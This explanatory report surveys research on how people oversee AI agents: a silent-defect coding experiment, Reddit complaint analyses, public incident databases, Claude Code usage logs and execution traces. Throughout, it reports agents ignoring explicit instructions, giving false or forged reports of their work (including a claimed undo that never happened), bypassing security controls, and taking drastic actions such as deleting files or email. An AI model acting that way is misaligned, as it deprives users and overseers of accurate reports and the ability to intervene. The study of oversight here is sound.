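A visible list of restrictions would help users before anything goes wrong. In February 2026, an OpenClaw user could ask how much of the context window was in use and which files filled it. Yue could not have learned from either answer whether "don't action until I tell you to" was still in force. The software would have to produce the list, since a model that had lost a restriction would probably omit it. The best time to show the list would be right after a compaction, when the software could also ask the user about any restriction that had disappeared. Users may still ignore the list, as many of the 747 pilots ignored their mode labels, so it is a poor substitute for a permission.

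OpenClaw later added a guard that aborts a run if the agent keeps repeating itself after a compaction. According to IT-Huset's *Feature Atlas*, the guard looks for the same tool call with the same result. Yue's agent was making progress, so each round of deletion would probably have returned different emails and not triggered the guard.

Reversible deletion is the only one of these fixes that still helps after all the others have failed, and it works even if nobody knows the cause. It has to be set up beforehand, and any backups have to be outside the agent's access. When Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's drive partition while clearing a project's cache, its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. PocketOS had backups, but the same token could delete both the data and the backups.

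## An experiment with 36 programmers: noticing silent errors by a coding agent

Summer Yue knew at once that her agent was deleting email, because its commands appeared in the chat. A coding agent can fail less visibly, by writing code that runs and passes its tests but breaks one of the user's requirements. This is a silent defect, an error that no failed check or warning reveals. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a preprint released in October, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects in an agent's code and recorded what programmers did before accepting it.

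### Twelve interviews

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its output with little checking. Some had done so deliberately because they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. Others realised only afterwards how little they had checked. One of these said that finding the AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". One participant had checked the AI's work carefully at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well, much as Yue became overconfident after weeks of success with a toy inbox.

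People could also keep interacting with the agent without evaluating anything. They approved commands or told the agent that something still didn't work, but cared only whether the program ran in the end.

Like the survey that asked pilots about missed mode changes, these interviews can't show how often people miss errors. In programming, researchers can plant an error and see whether the programmer removes it.

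### Six tasks each

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions for managing a gym's classes and members.

For each function, the participant read a brief that listed the requirements and gave an example. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, where the participant could read it, change it, run it with their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Before the participant could submit the code, it had to pass the pre-merge checks, a set of automatic tests whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

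In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it passed the checks but had a silent defect. In the remaining two, it had a cruder error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, in the same order. Between rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had really performed.

### The missing refunds

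In the billing task, the function had to work out how much each member owed. It should have added up the approved charges, subtracted any refunds and ignored cancelled charges. The silent defect made it ignore refunds too. If $A$ is the sum of a member's approved charges and $R$ the sum of their refunds, then

$$\text{correct total} = A - R, \qquad \text{faulty total} = A$$

The two totals differ only if $R$ is above zero. Suppose a participant tests the function with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30. This is a sensible test of something the brief mentions, but both versions return $50, so it passes. With an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the correct function returns zero and the faulty one still returns $50. A participant who never tests a refund won't see the defect by running the code, however many times they run it, but could find it by reading the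 code.

When the same task had a visible failure instead, the function returned an empty result, and the checks caught it.

### How many defects participants resolved

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent): 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. One further task had no usable outcome. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

| Task | What the silent defect did | Resolved |
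|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Separated labels such as "HIIT" and "hiit" again after merging them | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Left members out of a class if they had already attended another | 3 of 12 |
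| Conflicts | Merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended | 1 of 12 |

The defect in the conflicts task was a single "less than or equal to" that should have been "less than". Only a test with two back-to-back classes would reveal it, and even then the output would show one long booking, which may not look like an error. Output showing that a member owes $50 after a full refund is easier to recognise as wrong. Because the tasks differed so much, the overall figure of 39 per cent is a poor guide to how many silent defects programmers would catch in other code.

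Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of their silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, possibly because people who often delegate work to agents seldom learn which defects they missed, so they get little practice at finding them.

The link with Python skill is uncertain because the groups at either end of the skill range were so small. In a related experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues asked 86 programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and programmers can use it to test a function. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who judged well. Skill may matter more when people have to invent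 a test and repair the code, as they did in the agent study, than when they only have to judge assertions.

### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more to evaluate the code than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each case went wrong.

| What happened in the 43 missed cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
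| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example in the brief | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| The participant obtained evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not repair it successfully | 4 |

Two-thirds of the misses therefore happened because the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. One participant said of the example and the pre-merge check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another asked the agent to handle edge cases, and a third had it write the tests. Delegating tests can work if the user understands what they cover, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds will probably write tests that expect the wrong total. The code and the tests would then agree because both depend on the same mistaken source,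 as the Royal Majesty's two calculated positions did.

Participants who tested for the task's particular risks usually succeeded. They obtained evidence of the defect in 35 cases, understood it in 30 and repaired the code in 26. Participants resolved two more defects without such a test. In contrast, most of the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the "VNAV ALT" label did nothing. A likely reason is that a programmer who enters a charge and an equal refund already expects the answer to be zero, while the pilots had either no expectation to compare with the label or the wrong one.

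A rough calculation shows where help would have made the most difference. Of the 40 participants' attempts that examined a relevant risk, 26 ended in a repair. If all 71 had done so and succeeded at the same rate, participants would have resolved about 46 defects:

$$71 \times \frac{26}{40} \approx 46$$

If they had instead chosen the same tests but understood and acted on all the resulting evidence, they would have resolved 37. The first figure is probably too high, since people who didn't think of testing refunds might also have been worse at the later steps. Still, it suggests that an interface should help users decide what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues propose showing what the passed checks establish and which requirements they leave untested, though they did not try this in the experiment. For the billing task, the interface could show that no check included a refund.

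Professional developers also rely on passing tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because reviewing test results was much quicker than reading code. One thought that people could stop reading the code if the tests were good enough, but insisted that a human would have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them. In the billing task, a human reviewing the tests would have had to notice that the refund test was missing.

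### Why participants improved in the second round

Participants went beyond the required checks about as often in the second round (about 91 per cent of cases) as in the first (about 92 per cent). The clearest change was that they got better at recognising the defect when they had evidence of it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They also seemed to choose better tests, but this improvement could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

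Learning their first-round results probably helped participants in the second round. One had expected to pass all three tasks in the first round but failed one, and then suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions", which was reasonable in an experiment. On the job, programmers aren't told which silent defects they have just accepted, so the second-round figure may be too optimistic for ordinary work. Participants had also had more practice with the interface by then.

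### Confidence, activity and effective checking

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they have checked), behavioural oversight (what an observer can see them do) and effective oversight (whether they remove the defect). The table compares several measures for silent defects that participants resolved and those they missed.

| Measure | Resolved | Missed |
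|---|---|---|
| Confidence out of 5, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence out of 5, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| How thoroughly they felt they had checked, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

In 34 of the 43 missed cases, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Someone who never tests a refund sees what they would see if the code were correct, so nothing prompts them to lower their rating. Average confidence was 4.08 in the conflicts task, where one participant in 12 found the defect, and 3.83 in the tags task, where half did. Learning about their earlier failures lowered participants' average confidence by less than a tenth of a point.

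Kaufman and Murali's experiment shows that people can miss errors even when asked to judge whether each assertion is right. Participants accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions. Plain-language explanations did not improve their judgement overall, and explanations that left out part of the condition made them more confident than having no explanation. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

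Activity was a poor sign of careful checking because useless checks look much like useful ones. For instance, rerunning the example in the brief produces the same clicks as testing a refund. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Participants who resolved a defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about the requirements. But a person who has stopped paying attention doesn't type either, so software could not safely treat a pause as evidence of careful checking.

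Participants who found a defect then had to repair the code and test it again, so some of the extra five minutes they took came after the discovery. In Kaufman and Murali's study, where nobody had to repair anything, people who correctly rejected a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who wrongly accepted one. Careful checking therefore probably does take longer, but more time doesn't guarantee a better result. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task and 6.1 on the billing task, although they were far more successful at billing.

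Across all participants, people's eyes came to rest on fewer points per minute during tasks in which they resolved the defect than when they missed it. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern, so the overall difference must partly reflect differences between people. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

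Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. The 16 who resolved one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing, when those who had just found an error had good reason to think they had been thorough, so the ratings might not have been a useful warning before the code went in.

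### After a visible failure

Overall, seeing a check fail made no difference to how often participants resolved silent defects, even though it showed that the agent could make mistakes. They resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before a failed check in the same round and 40 per cent of those that came after it.

However, the timing may have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If the order had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 5 per cent of the time. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each defect's average resolution rate. Two of the tasks, equipment and waitlist, appeared in both groups.

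This is still weak evidence, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Each participant met the same order in both rounds, so the 11 cases came from only six people, and a group that small could easily include several weaker programmers by chance. The adjustment for difficulty relies on about 12 attempts at each task. The counts also seem to contain a small error. The overall figures imply that participants resolved 14 silent defects after a visible failure, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's result is two of 11.

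It does fit what happens in some other settings. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with an automated car and let them watch YouTube on a tablet. Drivers watched the road more after the car swerved into the next lane, but soon went back to their videos once it was driving normally again. Their trust took longer to recover. People may still feel wary after they stop watching closely, which would explain why some of the programmers said failures had made them more careful.

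The visible failures might also have led participants to trust the checks too much. The checks had caught the agent's error and a comment had explained it, so a participant could reasonably have expected them to catch the next error too.

### Single functions and long agent runs

The researchers chose the defects, so the experiment cannot show how often a real agent makes such errors. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be with a reliable agent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling images missed more targets when targets were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only a tenth of the images contained one. Rare silent defects might be similarly easy to miss. But one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt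 unimportant, and programmers might check more carefully when a mistake would cost their employer money.

Each task also involved a single function and a short list of requirements. Participants knew which code to examine, and they examined it after the agent had finished. An agent that works for hours may change hundreds of files, and its supervisor has to decide which ones to test. The experiment could not show how well people make that choice, or whether they would notice a problem while the agent was still working, when stopping it might prevent further damage. The study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had the same limitation, because the developers they interviewed mostly delegated small tasks.

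In a long run, later work can also depend on an early mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through a run and led to a visible failure much later. If an agent building a billing system ignored refunds at the start, it might then write invoices, reports and reminders using the wrong totals. Fixing the original function would not correct invoices already sent.

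Faulty code is also only one of the ways agents fail their users. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it in 17.8 per cent of the episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work. That figure excludes any defects the developers missed. An agent may also exceed its permissions or report work it has not done, and testing the finished function would not reveal either problem.

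## Incident records, user reports and usage logs of deployed AI agents

In the experiment with 36 programmers, the researchers could count the defects that participants missed because they had planted every one. In everyday use, nobody knows how many errors agents make, so nobody can count the ones that users miss. Researchers have to rely on divergences that somebody noticed and reported, or on logs of what users did. Three large studies from 2026 use complaints on Reddit, incidents reported in the press and the usage logs of a coding agent.

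### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected. An agent that edited a file after being told to ask first would count, but an agent's failure to solve a coding problem, an outage or a slow service would not.

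They read posts until they had 120 that described such a failure, and drew up categories from these. A language model then searched samples of the other posts for kinds of failure they had missed. They reviewed its suggestions and added six categories, for a total of 23. A model then classified every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, less than 3 per cent of the collection.

Two of the researchers checked the classifier by labelling 95 posts without seeing its labels. Averaged across the categories, 95 per cent of the classifier's labels were right, and it found 66 per cent of the failures they found. The 66 per cent is probably too high, because the classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts and only the other 25 were a random sample. If about 3 per cent of posts describe a failure, 25 random posts will probably contain one at most, so the check provides little evidence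 about failures the classifier missed completely.

| Complaint | Share of the 6,623 failures | Example from a post |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran on without making progress | 15.4% | An agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | (The category includes agents told to run the tests first) |
| It departed from an approved or expected plan | 11.5% | The user approved a plan, and the agent quietly did something else |
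| It gave a false report of its own actions | 10.3% | An agent reported updating 15 files but had not updated one of them |
| It used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% | An agent called a language model 50 times where a simple lookup would have worked |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% | (The category includes agents that changed files nobody had mentioned) |

The classification partly depends on each user's own diagnosis, which may be wrong. For example, two users might both see no change on the screen for ten minutes. If one blames a slow server, that post is a complaint about latency and doesn't count, but if the other decides that the agent is stuck in a loop, that post falls into the largest category in the table.

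The results also depend on who posts. Complaints about endless running were most common in communities for people who run language models on their own computers, perhaps because small setups are less stable. A community devoted to Anthropic's Claude supplied 46 per cent of the posts that described a failure.

Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about ignored instructions, departures from plans and similar failures fell from 31 to 21 per cent, while the share about endless running, wasted resources and stopping too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that users have responded by giving them larger jobs. This is plausible, but the share about ignored instructions would also fall if complaints about endless running doubled and nothing else changed, including how often agents ignored instructions.

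Nor can the table show how often each failure happens, because a failure has to pass through two filters before it becomes a post:

$$\text{posts} = \text{runs} \times p_{\text{occurs}} \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{posted}}$$

Suppose that, in a million runs, 20,000 agents get stuck and 100,000 claim to have done work they haven't. Users notice 90% of the stuck agents but only 20% of the false claims, and they post about one in every 100 failures they notice. That gives 180 posts about stuck agents and 200 about false claims. The two failures would look about equally common on Reddit, although false claims happened five times as often.

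### What users remember and what they recognise

Mittal and colleagues did not intend the Reddit shares to measure frequency. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 73 frequent agent users, nearly half of them software engineers. Participants first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Each then read short scenarios for roughly five of the 23 categories, one per category, and said whether they had experienced anything similar. They also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

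Only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure without help, and their accounts covered 14 categories. When participants read the scenarios, each category was recognised by at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress.

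How often people recalled a type of failure had almost no relation to how many recognised it from a scenario (a correlation of −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The correlation between the Reddit ranking and the survey was 0.03. With 23 categories and only 14 to 17 people rating each, the survey could easily have missed a modest relationship. Reddit posts and the survey also measure different things, since a failure that happens to everybody once will score high in the survey but may produce fewer posts than one that happens to a few people every day.

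The failures that participants rated most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5. Other failures rated both serious and hard to notice included taking drastic action without asking and giving a false report of work done. These ratings are predictions. Nobody tested whether participants would notice any of the failures, and 178 of the 365 ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure in question.

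People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. But people can't report what they never noticed, which was also a limit of the survey that asked pilots about missed mode changes. Five of the 17 people had seen an agent bypass a control, and that count is therefore better treated as a minimum for that group.

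When the survey asked what people would do after a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the instructions, at 36 per cent of the suggestions. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, whereas those who had experienced one preferred new instructions or more checking by hand. Mittal and colleagues see this as pragmatism. Changing the instructions is still a weak remedy for the 13 per cent of complaints in which the agent had ignored an instruction, as the Replit agent ignored the freeze.

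### False reports of completed work

An agent that keeps running for an hour gives the user a reason to check on it, but a false report removes that reason, much as the lamp at Three Mile Island did.

The agent that claimed to have updated 15 files had missed one, where it never called the new function it had defined. A user who opened one of the 15 at random would have had a one-in-15 chance of finding the problem. Opening five would have raised the chance to one in three, but if all five were correct, the user would probably have trusted the report more. Automatic checks do better because software can look at every file. False reports can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. One agent told its user that it couldn't send e-mail, although it was connected to a Gmail account.

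Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for safety failures in developers' public reports of problems with coding models and the agents built on them. Three language models voted on which of 16,586 reports to keep, and people reviewed the remaining 789 and confirmed 547. In 86 of these, the agent had claimed without evidence to have done something or investigated a problem. In 53, it had forged evidence, such as a test log. Some reports fell into both groups. Al Hasan and Biswas call these patterns "deception" and "fabrication", but use the terms only to describe what the agent wrote, not any intention behind it.

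The 86 cases are about 16 per cent of the total, compared with 10 per cent for false reports of actions on Reddit. The difference may reflect which cases were collected rather than how often agents make false reports. Al Hasan and Biswas kept only failures that affected safety, and developers may write a formal report mainly when something serious has happened.

In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said that it had undone the change and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no differences. Both statements were false. Running the comparison directly would have been a good check, but the agent's account of it was not independent evidence. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants had learned this and now always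 looks at the actual changes before accepting them.

An agent can also mislead a supervisor by leaving something out. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development database. The agent chose a database for large companies at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for a setup that should have cost about $30.

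### Incidents that reached public databases

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on two databases of public reports of harm or controversy involving AI, which together held 3,754 records. The researchers searched these for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then read the linked reports and discarded cases with no agent, no harm, or no breakdown between an agent and a person, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They use "agent" broadly, so the collection includes chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents.

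The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 qualifying incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total. The databases are also incomplete. A comparison of 20 incidents from one database and 16 from the other, all with "agent" in their titles, found only six that appeared in both. Many other incidents are probably in neither.

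The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to several. Four of the types concern a supervisor's ability to see what is happening and intervene. The researchers also recorded how autonomously the agent was working. At low autonomy, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, while at high autonomy the agent took the lead and the person delegated, approved or watched.

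| Type of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |

Limited visibility means that users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next. At low autonomy, users usually missed a single action. For example, an Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out only when the employee told them. At high autonomy, users could lose track of an entire task. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared while Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, was tidying a desktop, and the user could not see which files it was removing. Users can also miss commands that are waiting to run. An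 attacker got into a trading agent's control panel and queued commands that nobody noticed until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone.

Users with insufficient control cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. A German man's Alexa started playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and his neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. As agents do more by themselves, users depend more on limits they set beforehand or on switching off the whole function. Figma, a design software company, had to disable an AI design tool because it kept reproducing Apple's weather app.

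In cases of no timely intervention, the failure is visible but the user has no real chance to stop it. Apple's software sent a notification that a darts player had won a championship before the final had taken place, and nobody could step in before the message was delivered. A high-autonomy agent takes several steps, which should give people more chances to intervene, but it may finish them before anyone can react. At a financial firm, someone disguised a request for data as routine administration, and an agent exported 45,000 customer records. The firm had no approval step before the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had left.

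In an intervention or handoff failure, an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a human does not work. At low autonomy, the agent often continued the conversation. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they had rejected them. At high autonomy, the agent's actions accumulate while people are trying to stop it, as in the OpenClaw inbox case. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake despite staff efforts to stop it, and stopping it afterwards could not recall the technicians already on the road.

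The figures for late intervention stand out because 54 of the 60 incidents occurred at high autonomy. This is partly by definition, since someone involved at every step can usually object before the next one. The figures don't show that high autonomy made late intervention nine times as likely, because nobody knows how many runs at each level ended without incident. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when both the products and journalists' interests had changed. The coding grouped users who approve a plan with users who only see a summary afterwards, although the first group has a chance to prevent the failure.

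Press reports can be wrong about the details, too, as the doubtful claim that OpenClaw's deletions were irreversible suggests. Another of the 12 types, errors that went undetected until they had affected something or someone else, covers 152 incidents, more than any of the four in the table. In one, the website builder Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with this error. The databases could include these 152 incidents only because somebody eventually found the errors.

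### Interruptions and automatic approval in Claude Code

Usage logs avoid one of these filters, because the software records what happens whether or not users think it is worth reporting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. They can also interrupt it while it works.

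People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

According to Anthropic, new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes this pattern as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder, a news site, reported from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users interrupt 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, which is a large relative increase but means that they leave 91 turns in 100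 uninterrupted.

Claude also grouped a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason, which it inferred from each session. Users most often wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Users already had enough help in 7 per cent of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7 per cent, and had changed their minds about the task in 5 per cent. These last three reasons had little to do with an error by the agent. They add up to 19 per cent of interruptions, and the share could be higher because the list does not cover every reason.

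The 17 per cent includes both stuck agents and slow ones. If users often interrupted jobs that would have finished normally, the logs would record impatience or misdiagnosis as successful intervention.

Anthropic's reading has some support, since users must be present to interrupt an agent, and someone who supplies a technical correction has probably been following the work. But there are other explanations, two of which Anthropic mentions in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The default settings also push new users towards approving each action, so the early figures partly reflect the product's design.

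The users with 750 sessions may have worked differently from typical users from the start, rather than changing with experience. Anthropic limited the comparison to accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. The figures also describe groups, so they don't show whether the users who approve everything are the same ones who interrupt, and some could be approving everything and hardly looking.

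We can't tell from a higher interruption rate how much users miss. Suppose every interruption corrects a divergence. A user who interrupts nine turns out of 100 has caught 75 per cent of the divergences if the agent diverged in 12 turns, but only 30 per cent if it diverged in 30. The interruption rate in Anthropic's logs would be the same in both cases.

A fall in interventions is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so Anthropic concluded that people were getting better results with less need to step in. That may well be right, but it depends on a success rate that Claude itself judged.

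Anthropic found that people were less involved in more complex work on its public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. These figures may be too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Some drop is unavoidable because approving every step of a long task is impractical, but it leaves people less involved in the work where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

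### From reports to rates

None of the three studies has both a count of all runs and a count of all failures, including the ones nobody noticed. The first is needed to calculate a failure rate, and the second to calculate a detection rate.

| Source | Frequency | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Show that a kind of failure happens, but not in what share of runs | Contain only failures that someone noticed |
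| Survey of 73 users | Gives a rough minimum for how many in this group have met each failure | Shows which failures people expect to miss, but not which they do miss |
| Public incident databases | Give a minimum number of public cases, weighted towards dramatic ones | Show how some failures came to light, and whether anyone could still act |
| Claude Code logs | Give reliable rates for interruptions and automatic approvals, but not for errors | Record reactions, so a divergence that drew no reaction looks like normal work |

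Usage logs come closest to showing how often agents diverge from commands and how often users notice, because they include uneventful sessions. Reviewers could sample sessions at random, compare what the user asked for with what the agent changed, and ask the user what they had noticed. If 500 sessions contained 40 divergences and users had noticed 24 of them, the failure rate would be 8 per cent and the detection rate 60 per cent. Reviewers would also miss some errors, so the true detection rate would probably be lower.

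Privacy makes this difficult for a company like Anthropic, which could not read the underlying sessions and had Claude classify them instead. An employer whose staff had agreed to a review could do it on a small scale, but would need to keep the original files as well as the conversations. A reviewer who saw only the agent's messages would be misled by the same false reports as the user.

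## Execution traces and debuggers: finding where an AI agent went wrong

A user who notices that an agent's work is wrong still has to find where the agent went wrong. The main evidence is the execution trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Many traces also contain the model's stated reasons for its actions, and traces from web agents often include screenshots.

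### A choir, a minibus and a wrong date

Suppose the secretary of a British choir asks an agent to arrange transport for a concert. The trace might look like this.

| Step | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | The secretary asks for a minibus to the concert and a parking permit from the hall |
| 2 | The agent opens the choir's notes and finds "Concert 05/06, 7 p.m., 14 singers" |
| 3 | The agent writes that the concert is on 6 May |
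| 4 | It searches for minibuses on 6 May and finds three |
| 5 | It chooses one for £140, although a similar one costs £130 |
| 6 | It reserves the minibus, and the hire firm confirms |
| 7 | It applies for a permit for 6 May, and the hall's website replies "No event on this date" |
| 8 | The agent writes that the hall's website must be out of date |
| 9 | It reports that the minibus is booked but parking is unavailable |

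The concert is on 5 June, but at step 3 the agent misread the date as 6 May. Steps 4 and 6 still went smoothly because the hire firm had minibuses on that date too. Nothing looks wrong until step 7, and because the error message comes from the hall, the secretary may well phone the hall to complain. Overpaying by £10 at step 5 was also a mistake, but it was unrelated to the missing permit.

An agent's first visible error often appears only when something contradicts a wrong assumption it made earlier. This can happen long after the agent made the assumption, as it did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

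Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a real case in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent's web search retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth in one of the rankings. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* and counted the film just below it. The final answer, at step 19, was five films instead of six. Someone who saw only that answer might have wrongly blamed the web search.

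### Three studies of people checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people find such errors with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

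In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten appetiser lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

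In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

Reading the trace carefully would not have caught every error. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

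Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display described the result in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum membership did not need to cover guests.

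| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the choir example, a flowchart would show the agent reading the notes, finding a minibus, reserving it and applying for a permit. Those are the right actions in the right order, and the wrong date would be hidden inside them. A list of assumptions would include "The concert is on 6 May", which the secretary could reject at a glance.

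### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

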